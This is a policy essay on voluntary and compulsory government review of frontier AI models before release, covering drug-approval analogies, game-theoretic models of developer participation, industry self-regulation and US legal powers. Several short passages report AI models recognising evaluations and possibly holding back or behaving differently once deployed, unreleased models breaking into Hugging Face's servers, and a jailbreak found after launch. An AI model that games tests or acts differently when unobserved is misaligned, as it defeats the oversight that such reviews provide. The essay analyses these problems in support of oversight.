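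Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, are more optimistic about approval. They like the FDA's series of stages because the developer would deal with the regulator throughout, which should leave fewer surprises at the end. They would also borrow from aircraft certification and from nuclear licensing, which requires features that prevent accidents after a reactor is built. Drawing on several systems seems a better use of the comparison than copying one agency, though it does little about the missing odds.

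### What tests before release can miss

An AI model, unlike a drug, can sometimes detect that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to classify records of conversations and tasks as coming from tests or ordinary use. The best models did far better than chance, though not quite as well as people. A model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test could pass a safety review and then act differently once customers have it.

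This matters less for a hacking test than for a test of behaviour. A model can't fake breaking into a practice network, so a high score is good evidence of ability. A low score is less informative, because the model may have held back or the testers may not have found the instructions and tools that bring out what it can do. After release, users will have months to find them. Thousands of hours of attacks before launch turned up no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, yet Amazon's researchers found a narrower one within days.

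Drug trials can also miss rare harms. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that no case will appear among 3,000 people given the drug in a trial. That is partly why drug makers must keep reporting problems after approval. The AI proposals include the same safeguard. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, and Anthropic suggests 15 days.

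A review at release can also come too late. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July were still in internal testing. A new drug can do little harm in the laboratory, but a developer's staff may give an unreleased model access to code, computers and the internet. The September letter to the Senate therefore asked for examination before internal use as well as before public release. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would normally send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. Mark and Scher would go further and require developers to pass a government review before training.

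The comparison with drugs arguably supports requiring permission at an early stage too. The FDA can stop a company from starting to test a drug in people, years before deciding whether the company may sell it. Amodei's proposal to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one is closer to that first permission than to final approval.

### What approval does besides blocking bad products

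Drug approval also makes companies produce evidence. Large trials are expensive and may show that a product doesn't work, so a company with no legal duty to run one might sensibly choose not to find out. Before 1962, the law didn't require drug makers to show that their drugs worked. Requiring trials changes what companies learn about their products, even if the FDA never rejects any.

Approval also gives buyers a reason to trust the product. A doctor can't test a new heart drug herself, and she shouldn't rely on the salesman's word. If she can't tell good drugs from bad ones, the maker of a good drug has trouble getting a fair price or even persuading her to consider it. A credible outside check solves this problem for both of them. Strict review can therefore help honest companies sell more, although that benefit has to be weighed against the delays and lost drugs that Peltzman and others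 described.

The 30-day hacking test in the executive order can do very little of this. It may produce evidence that would not otherwise exist, but only about one ability, and customers never see the results. Even if customers knew that a model was covered, they would learn only that it was good at hacking, which is not a reason for a hospital to use it in its booking system. The test is valuable because it gives defenders a head start.

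Public risk reports and published outside reviews would come much closer. If Anthropic's framework became law, a bank choosing between two models could read what an independent evaluator thought of each developer's safety claims. Publication might be worth more than the veto, because it would affect every covered model, not just the few that someone tries to stop.

### Too few experts

The most practical objection to compulsory review is that the government lacks the staff to do it. CAISI is small, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the Energy Department a large new job with no new money. Anthropic admits that a mature set of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet either.

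Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that private verifiers can grow faster than a government agency, and the bill gives them time to do so. The largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the government first licensed one with room for a client. That delay is realistic, but it is long in a field where developers release new models every few months. If no organisation qualified for a licence, the requirement to hire one would never take effect.

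Private verifiers bring a conflict of interest, because the company chooses who checks it. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign good ones at random. The FRONTIER Act relies more on deterrence, since a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This should discourage lazy approval. It may also make verifiers overcautious, as the threat of blame did to the FDA's reviewers, though a verifier that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. Random assignment looks like the better protection.

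### Rules that suit the biggest companies

Critics also fear that large developers will shape the rules to suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition encourages carelessness, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. A leader gains if everyone behind it has to slow down. Mowshowitz, who wants strong rules, objects that even the best practice Anthropic offers as an example is "woefully inadequate". A law based on what leading companies already do could therefore favour those companies and still be too weak.

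The size thresholds answer part of this. A start-up with a few million dollars in revenue would not meet the FRONTIER Act's test for hiring a verifier, so the cost would fall on a few very large companies. The thresholds would not stop those companies from lobbying over the rules. But voluntary review is worse in this respect, because the biggest developers got to comment on a framework that smaller ones cannot read, whereas anyone can read a bill and opponents can try to amend it.

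### Standards that don't exist yet

Staff and independence will not help much if nobody knows what counts as safe enough. The Institute for Security and Technology says most of what OpenAI's plan needs to work "has yet to be built", including the threshold definitions and the institutions that would do the assessing. If a law required models to pass a review today, officials would have to devise the test themselves.

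Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks the FRONTIER Act avoids this by licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, likewise expects competing verifiers to improve their methods. The government could revoke a licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. Flexible methods are an advantage over a fixed test, but an official would still need some kind of standard to decide whether a verifier's plan was good enough before granting a licence.

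Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a well-designed licensing law, but they think its biggest obstacle is the slow process of making agency rules. Carpenter and Ezell suggest learning from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods, which could make approval more workable later.

These problems count heavily against a compulsory pass mark but much less against compulsory testing. Officials can require developers to hand over models, answer questions and report accidents even if they haven't agreed on what is safe enough. Those requirements would cover developers that don't want to take part, and what officials learn would help build the standards that approval would need.

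## Why a developer may take part or stay out

Whether Congress needs to require review depends on how many developers would agree to it without a law. In the weeks after Trump signed the order, several American law firms wrote guides for companies deciding whether to take part, and they wrote more about the risks than the rewards. In *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside*, Law360 doubted that the voluntary approach would work while the trade-offs stayed so unclear.

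### What a developer can gain

Outside testers may find a flaw, such as a weak safeguard, early enough for the developer to fix it easily and quietly before launch. The Fable 5 suspension showed how disruptive a late discovery can be, though government testers had examined that model before launch and missed the jailbreak.

Government testers also know things that a company can't easily find out. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, so its staff have a good idea of which attacks work against real targets, and much of that knowledge is classified. But the developer may not learn much from them, because officials only have to share their assessments "as appropriate". Companies might learn more from the order's separate clearinghouse for software flaws, which the law firm Ropes & Gray expects could give them valuable intelligence about vulnerabilities.

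The value of goodwill is harder to estimate. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June because it thought this was the best route to a wide release, which suggests that it valued good relations with officials more than two weeks of sales. But goodwill can disappear quickly. Anthropic had worked with government testers for almost two years and still got only 90 minutes' warning.

Review may also help a developer defend itself if someone later uses its model to cause harm. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order*, a guide from the law firm Jenner & Block, that developers that decline testing could be criticized if a model turns out to damage national security. Ropes & Gray add that when most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, the scheme tends to become a "standard of care", the precautions that a court expects from a reasonable company. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI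 all submit their models, a fourth developer that doesn't might look negligent.

This defence is weaker than the one a formal approval might provide. The order's section on frontier models gives participants no protection from lawsuits. The process also doesn't end with an official finding that the model is safe, so a developer could only tell a court that it had let the government examine it.

### What review can cost

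Delay is the most obvious drawback of taking part. Wiley (2026), in *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, advises developers to work out early how taking part would affect their timelines. The delay may be shorter than the review if the developer runs its own final tests at the same time.

Leaks could be far more damaging. A model's files may have cost billions of dollars to produce, and a thief can copy them. Wiley, a lawyer at Lewis Brisbois, pointed out in June that the government had not yet settled how it would protect them. She suggests developers ask exactly what they would hand over and who would receive it. Cooper and colleagues worry about foreign spies and public records requests, and want developers to insist on both legal and technical protection. Ropes & Gray says a foreign developer's own government might also object to its giving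 a model to an American spy agency.

Testers may also find something that leads officials to restrict the model. A review gives officials a score for a new model's hacking ability, when otherwise they may only suspect that it is good at hacking. Because the criteria are classified, the developer can't easily judge this risk before it agrees to the test. Staying out lets the developer launch first, but the risk remains because officials can test the model once it is on sale.

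The last risk is that the review produces evidence for a lawsuit. Ropes & Gray warns that a court could later order companies to hand over what they had told the clearinghouse about vulnerabilities. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may protect some of this material, but companies would need to check that theirs qualifies. Testing presumably carries the same risk. If officials tell a developer about a flaw and it releases the model anyway, lawyers for a hospital harmed by that flaw could show that the developer knew about it.

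A review record helps a developer that fixed the problems testers found and hurts one that didn't. A company that expects bad results and doubts it could fix the problems in time therefore has a legal reason to avoid the test.

### The decision as an inequality

If a developer cares only about money, it should stay out when

*C* > *B* + *P*

Here *C* is the expected cost of review, *B* is its expected benefit, and *P* is the expected penalty for staying out. "Expected" means each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability, so a 10% chance of losing $200 million counts as $20 million. *P* includes any harm to the developer that staying out makes more likely, such as a suspension, a lost government contract or a damaging lawsuit.

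In an invented example, a developer expects its new model to bring in $20 million a day. If officials come to distrust the model after release, they may force it off the market for 18 days, roughly as long as Fable 5 was unavailable. The developer would lose $360 million in revenue. Taking part in review makes a suspension less likely but delays the launch. For simplicity, all other costs and benefits are zero.

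| Delay from review | Cost of the delay | Fall in the chance of suspension needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | $100 million | About 28 percentage points |
| 10 days | $200 million | About 56 percentage points |
| 18 days | $360 million | 100 percentage points |
| 30 days | $600 million | No fall is large enough |

The figure in the first row is $100 million divided by $360 million, or about 0.28. A developer that thinks review would cut its risk of suspension from 40% to 10% should accept a 5-day delay, because that 30-point reduction is slightly more than the 28 points needed. It should never accept a 30-day delay, because even a certain suspension would cost it only 18 days of sales.

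The result depends on the ratio of 5 days to 18. The $20 million appears in both the cost of the delay and the cost of the suspension, so it cancels out, and a developer earning a tenth as much would face the same choice.

A fall of 28 points is large. If the developer thinks it has only a 10% chance of suspension without review, review can lower that chance by at most 10 points, so the longest delay worth accepting is 1.8 days. On these assumptions, most developers would stay out unless they thought the government was quite likely to act against them.

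The assumptions understate the case for review in some ways. A late launch only postpones some sales, and customers keep paying for the old model in the meantime. A suspension probably costs more per day than a delay, because customers have already built the model into their products and some will leave for good. If each day of suspension cost $40 million, the total would be $720 million. A 5-day delay would then be worthwhile if review cut the risk of suspension by 14 percentage points, and a 30-day delay would be worthwhile if review cut it by more than 83 points.

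Other costs make review less attractive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the testers' findings lead officials to ask for a further 13-day wait, as long as OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6. That adds $26 million to the expected cost of review and raises the fall needed to justify the 5-day delay to 35 points.

The developer's calculation also leaves out most of the harm to other people, so staying out can be a sound decision for the company even if it is bad for everyone else.

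### Adding a rival

The cost of waiting depends on whether competitors wait too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two developers are about to release similar models. Review costs each developer $40 million in staff time and other risks. Each reviewed model makes a major AI-assisted cyberattack less likely, which is worth $60 million to each developer because the public would blame the whole industry for an attack. If only one developer waits for review, it loses $100 million in sales to its rival.

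The table shows each company's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with neither model going through review. Company A's result comes first.

| | B takes part | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes part** | 80, 80 | −80, 160 |
| **A stays out** | 160, −80 | 0, 0 |

If B takes part, A gets 160 by staying out and 80 by taking part. If B stays out, A gets 0 by staying out and loses 80 by taking part. A therefore does better by staying out whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both stay out and get 0, although each would get 80 if both took part.

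More generally, let *r* be the cost of review, *b* the benefit to each company from each reviewed model, and *s* the sales a company loses by waiting alone. Each company stays out if *r* + *s* is greater than *b*. Both would rather take part together than both stay out if 2*b* is greater than *r*. If *r* is 40 and *s* is 100, both companies stay out despite that preference whenever *b* is between 20 and 140.

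In this example, a penalty of more than $80 million for staying out would solve the problem. Preventing customers from switching during the review would also solve it, because each company would then choose to take part for a $60 million benefit at a cost of $40 million. A common waiting period for both companies would prevent that switching.

The assumption that blame spreads across an industry is realistic. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that the costs of failed self-regulation often fall on the industry as a whole. The assumption about lost sales is more doubtful, since a large customer may not change suppliers over a delay of a few weeks. Real developers also face the same rivals at every release, so each might keep accepting review as long as the others do, though this becomes difficult if nobody can see who has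 taken part.

### Silence as bad news

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed a well-known argument that companies will reveal what they know even without a penalty. They considered a seller who can prove what its product is like but may say nothing.

Suppose ten developers each have a model with a different safety score from 1 to 10, with 10 the safest. Each developer knows its score and can publish it, but can't lie about it. If all ten keep quiet, customers assume that each model scores the average, 5.5. The developers with scores of 6 to 10 then have a reason to publish. Customers work out that the silent ones score between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 publish as well. This continues until only the developer with a score of 1 is silent, and customers can infer its score from its silence.

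*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that a particular furnace costs less to own over its lifetime. A sensible customer will wonder what other charts the salesman has. By the same logic, a developer that declines a safety review invites people to assume the worst.

For this to work, customers must know that the developer has something to reveal, be able to check what it reveals, and notice when it says nothing. The American scheme for AI models meets all three conditions poorly. The benchmark is classified, so a developer with a reassuring result can't easily prove it. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies knows the framework's details. If a developer says nothing about review, an outsider can't tell whether it refused,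 had a model below the threshold, or was exempt.

A developer can announce that it took part. In July, Google said that the government had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini. But customers don't know what officials found, and a developer could make the same announcement after a worrying result. It also isn't clear what a good result would be. A high hacking score is alarming to a regulator but might attract a security company that wants to use a model to find holes in its own software.

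Testing also costs money, which complicates the argument. Milgrom considers whether sellers who have to pay for testing will do too much or too little of it. A developer that has never had its model tested has no bad score to hide. Customers would have to distrust it for skipping the test, which is reasonable but requires them to know that it had the chance to take one.

The argument is much stronger when the audience is the government, because officials know which developers they invited and which ones took part. They can treat a refusal as a sign that something is wrong even if the public never hears about it. So a developer may take part mainly to reassure officials who could cause trouble for it, and how much that matters depends on what those officials could do.

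### A threat behind the request

Environmental economists have long studied why companies take part in voluntary programs, because governments often ask them to cut pollution more than the law requires. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, treat such agreements as a bargain between a regulator and a polluter. Both sides know that the legislature may impose a rule if they fail to agree. The polluter volunteers to pay a known, modest cost now rather than risk a larger one later.

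Suppose a law would force a developer to accept a 30-day delay that costs $600 million, or $20 million a day. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance of such a law, and believes that cooperating would prevent it, it should be willing to spend up to $60 million on voluntary review, which is equivalent to three days of delay. If the chance of a law rises to 50%, it should accept up to 15 days.

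In their 1997 working paper *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli find that a regulator and a single company can always reach an agreement that benefits both. Voluntary measures give the company more flexibility and save the government some administrative work. But how much the company agrees to do depends on how likely a law is. If a law is unlikely, the two still reach an agreement, but it requires little of the company. The number of developers that have signed testing agreements is therefore poor evidence of how much testing they would accept.

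When several companies face the threat, some may still stay out. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, describe two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and make a profit of $100. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 and will tax both firms if they miss the target. If each firm cuts 2 units, each makes $96. If one firm makes the whole cut of 4 units, it makes $84 while the other still makes $100. If neither acts, the tax leaves each with $64, so a firm is better off making the whole cut alone than facing the tax.

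Each firm would rather the other paid for the cut, but $84 is still better than $64, so one firm makes the whole cut and the other makes none. If both were taking part, either could gain $4 by dropping out, because the other would make up the difference to avoid the tax. The threat of the tax gets the industry to meet its target, but it doesn't get both firms to take part.

An industry can meet a pollution target without every firm's help, but officials who test Anthropic's and Google's models learn very little about the hacking ability of a third developer's model. Threatening the whole industry with a law could therefore bring in enough companies to reassure Congress while leaving the most dangerous model untested. Officials would do better to threaten the companies that stay out.

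The effect of a threat also depends on whether the penalty can cover past conduct. Segerson and Wu (2006), in *Nonpoint pollution control*, study farmers whose fertiliser and other chemicals run off into the same lake or river. They show that a regulator can get the farmers to meet a water quality target by threatening a tax, without ever collecting it. But if the tax can apply only to future pollution, the farmers may miss the target, or some may leave the work to others. If the regulator can also charge them for the period when they missed the target, it can design the tax so that all of them do their share.

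AI executives seem to fear this kind of backward-looking penalty, judging by their warnings to Ramkumar. That fear could lead a developer to take part even if it doesn't expect Congress to pass anything.

But a threat only encourages developers to take part if doing so offers some protection from it. In Segerson and Wu's model, a group that meets the target pays no tax. Anthropic let the government test its safeguards and suffered a suspension anyway. If other developers conclude that officials will act against any model that frightens them, reviewed or not, they have less reason to accept even a short delay for review. The government would get more volunteers if it promised not to restrict a reviewed model without new evidence.

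### The chemical industry's experiment

American chemical companies tried something close to a scheme without penalties. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

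*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains that the programme had little power to enforce its codes. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets for cutting pollution and graded its own progress once a year. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and antitrust law limited how far competitors could punish each other.

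To find out whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that factories had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, since the reports covered substances ranging from gases used as weapons to food colouring. They then estimated how much pollution a plant of a given size and type would normally produce, and measured how far each plant was above or below that.

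Companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than expected, were larger, had well-known names or made little besides chemicals. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the period, but members improved no faster than before the programme began.

The evidence that membership made companies worse is not very strong. When King and Lenox ran a stricter test that compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, though that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not speed up its members' progress on pollution. It may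 have helped prevent accidents, since some later research found that members had fewer.

Dirtier companies joined Responsible Care more often, probably because they had the most to gain from looking respectable and the programme required little of them. Whether a developer volunteers for AI review may therefore be a poor guide to how careful it is. King and Lenox describe membership as a kind of insurance, since a company accused of causing damage could show that it had followed accepted practice. Lawyers now think AI review could provide the same defence.

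Government testing of AI is more demanding than Responsible Care because officials examine the model themselves, and a developer can't pass a hacking test by describing its management practices. But if officials keep the results secret, the public sees only that the developer took part, so a company with a worrying model gets the same credit as one with a safe model.

The chemical industry later tried to fix the programme's weaknesses. An industry representative told Duke University's student newspaper, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002), that the association had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005, members had to be certified by independent auditors. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants and found no clear average effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic found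 no statistically significant effect on accidents either (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*). Certification may have had effects too small for these studies to detect, but outside audits evidently did not greatly improve the programme's results.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry, which set up its own safety institute. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful schemes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often use outside checks too. The threat probably matters more than the checks, given the weak results of certification. But the nuclear industry was also smaller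 and less competitive than the chemical industry, so the regulator may not be the only reason its scheme worked better.

### Staying out without refusing

A developer can avoid review without refusing openly. An open refusal is risky because officials know immediately and may assume the worst. Quieter methods reduce the expected penalty because officials may never notice or may be unable to prove anything. Suppose an open refusal would certainly cost a developer $200 million, while a quiet method would cost $300 million if discovered but has only a 20% chance of discovery. The quiet method's expected penalty is $60 million, so a developer that would never refuse openly might choose it.

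The easiest way to skip review is to decide that the model doesn't qualify for it. The framework's phrase "state-of-the-art" leaves room for that, as Ramkumar's sources warned. A developer could test its model with simple instructions and few tools, get a mediocre score and conclude in good faith that it had nothing to submit. This is hard to police because the developer may be right, and officials would need to test the model after release to find out.

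A developer can also take part in name only and still announce that it worked with the government. Cooper and colleagues point out that companies can choose "when and how to engage" with the review. The 30 days are only a maximum, so a company could hand over its model on a Thursday and launch the following Monday. It could provide only a version that still has its safeguards, or limit how many requests the government's testers can send, which matters because a complicated attack may take thousands of attempts.

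If officials look for the marked jump in hacking ability that Sacks described, they could miss gains spread over several small releases. Suppose a jump of 15 points on some scale would attract attention. A developer could release five versions, each 4 points better than the one before, and finish 20 points ahead without a jump that large. Many companies release models this way for ordinary commercial reasons, so officials couldn't infer much from the pattern. A fixed threshold would still catch the version that crossed it.

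A developer can choose not to release a model and use it only in-house. The order's review period ends when trusted partners get the model, which never happens if the model stays in-house. The developer gives up sales but keeps much of the model's value, because it can still use the model to write software, do research or help build the next one. A model used only in-house can still harm outsiders, as happened to Hugging Face in July.

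Finally, an American developer can qualify for the framework's reported exemption by publishing its model's weights. This is an expensive way to avoid a 30-day review for a company that makes its money selling access to its models, because anyone could then run the model without paying the company. It costs much less for a company like Nvidia, which publishes open models and makes its money from the chips that run them. Most developers that publish weights do so for reasons unrelated to review. But the exemption gives an undecided company one more reason to publish its weights, and that is the only form of release it can't take back.

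## What the law lets a government do when a developer stays out

The executive order gives officials very little power to act against a developer that skips review. It is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and a president can command a private company only with power from the Constitution or an act of Congress. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), after President Truman ordered his Commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The seizure was unlawful because no statute authorised it.

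Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that a compulsory permit for AI models would fail for the same reason. The order cites no statute that could support one, so courts would quickly block it. This means Trump could not have imposed licensing by executive order alone, even if he had not disclaimed it.

Two standard clauses at the end of the White House text matter more. One preserves "the authority granted by law" to every department, so the Commerce Department kept all its export powers. Under the other, the order creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government. If officials kept a model for 45 days instead of 30, or let it leak, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order. It would have to rely on a signed agreement with the agency or on another law, such as the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees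 to disclose a company's secrets without authority.

The Accord has no more legal force than the order. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to set up: controls on a model during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". It suggests that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

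Signing the Accord doesn't commit a company to pre-release review, because none of the Accord's four layers involves giving a model to the government.

### Powers that officials already had

Officials have four older powers that they could use against a developer that skips review.

| Power | What the government has to show | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | The technology needs a licence, and the transaction counts as an export | Stop foreigners from getting the model |
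| Defense Production Act | The order or demand serves national defence | Put its own orders first, or demand information |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | An adversary could sabotage or spy on government systems through the supplier | Shut the supplier out of sensitive contracts |
| Government purchasing | Usually only a preference for another supplier | Stop buying |

Of these powers, only export controls have taken a model away from the public. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send sensitive goods, software and technology abroad. The department usually publishes its rules, but it can also tell a single company in a private letter that the company now needs a licence. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately, with no public comment.

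Commerce has often used such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the June letter to Anthropic unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national worldwide. The letter was also the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

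### Is using a model an export?

The letter's legal basis was weak in places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. That regulation is an odd basis for a ban that also covered Canadians, and the letter did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The letter also cited a more fitting section of the 2018 Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

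The larger doubt is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. The export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

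Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the government's argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use product they exist for. This is a good argument about the model's files, but it doesn't show that using the model remotely is the same as receiving those files.

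Officials could also point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. This might let a user extract much of what the model can do. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to reverse engineering ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, but the rules on deemed exports still exclude finished programs. If that possibility doesn't count as a release, distillation probably shouldn't either.

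Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself be an export. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

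The government therefore has a strong claim to control a model's files, but its claim to control use of the model over the internet is doubtful. Even a control on the files alone could hurt a developer badly, because it would keep foreign employees from working on the model. Rozenshtein warns that those employees might include the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government.

Export controls are weakest against a company that publishes its weights. The rules exclude software that is already widely available. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can reduce these risks only at certain chokepoints. A letter to the developer would have to arrive before publication, so officials would need to know about the release in advance.

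### Why the courts have not settled it

A company that thinks an agency has acted unreasonably usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act. The 2018 Act rules out most such suits over export controls because it exempts those decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on public rulemaking and judicial review, according to the text published by GovInfo. S&P Global reports that Kessler told Congress other agencies had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and had not needed to.

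A company can still argue that a control violates the Constitution or that the department plainly exceeded its powers. The second argument rarely works, and the Supreme Court compared it to a "Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). The 2018 Act guarantees a hearing before the department imposes a civil penalty, but a company would have to break the rule to get one, and a wilful violation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

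Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that the government had gone beyond the 2018 Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026) and that the controls wrongly restricted informational materials, which a separate law on economic sanctions protects. The company dropped the case after Anthropic's models came back (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so the court never ruled on whether access to a model is an export.

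The lack of a court ruling favours the government, because a frontier developer loses so much each day its model is offline that it will usually negotiate, even if it would probably win in court a year later.

### Orders, blacklists and purchasing

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill government orders before other customers' orders when national defence requires it. The Act also lets the government demand information about industries that matter to defence. President Biden used this power in an October 2023 executive order to make developers report on the training and safety tests of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

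Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic during their contract dispute in February 2026, but did not carry out the threat. Against a developer that stays out of review, the Act's power to obtain information looks more useful than its power to place orders. Officials could ask for the company's own test results, though it is less clear that "information" includes a working copy of the model. Neither power clearly allows them to forbid a release. Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it.

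Hegseth instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Congress created this power to keep hostile countries from reaching government systems through a supplier. For military systems, the secretary must find that excluding the company is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available.

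In March a federal judge in California blocked the designation, finding that it was probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different statute, while it considered the case. Anthropic was still fighting the government in both cases in June, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*.

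Refusing to join a voluntary review would be a poor reason for such a label, because a refusal doesn't show that an adversary could sabotage anything. The label doesn't stop a company from selling to the public, but it can deter customers that do business with the Pentagon. Anthropic's experience suggests that an official may apply the label first and defend it in court later.

Officials need the least justification to stop buying a product. The government can mostly choose its suppliers as a private customer would, and an agency could reasonably refuse to buy a model that no outsider had tested. Government purchasing rules already influence AI models. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) describes them as part of a wider federal effort to dictate the values that models express. But officials may not cancel a company's business to punish its opinions. In February,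 Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the California judge suspended that instruction too.

### When a request becomes a threat

Officials may not need any of these powers if a developer does what they ask. They can lawfully ask, even bluntly. The Supreme Court distinguished lawful requests from unlawful coercion in two cases in which officials pressured one business to silence someone else.

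In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. Its letters thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that the commission could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done about the books. The commission had no power to ban anything, but the distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional censorship, because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

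The second case, *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), concerned Maria Vullo, who regulated New York's insurers. The NRA alleged that she told Lloyd's, an insurance market, she would be less interested in its unrelated violations if it stopped working with gun groups. The Court unanimously let the lawsuit go ahead. An official violates the First Amendment if, in context, a reasonable person could take the official's conduct as a threat made to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the business, whether the business felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

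By these standards, the government's request to OpenAI in June is a borderline case. The published accounts describe a polite request, and nobody has reported that officials mentioned a penalty. But the Commerce Department had power over the company and had used it against Anthropic two weeks earlier, and OpenAI behaved as if refusing would delay it. In July, Kessler warned that his bureau could limit models if developers did not follow the order's pathway. A request made after that warning would look much more like a threat.

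Whether a warning is lawful also depends on what it says. An official may tell a developer that its model needs an export licence if he honestly thinks the law requires one, but he may not offer to drop an unrelated investigation in return for delaying release if his purpose is to suppress speech.

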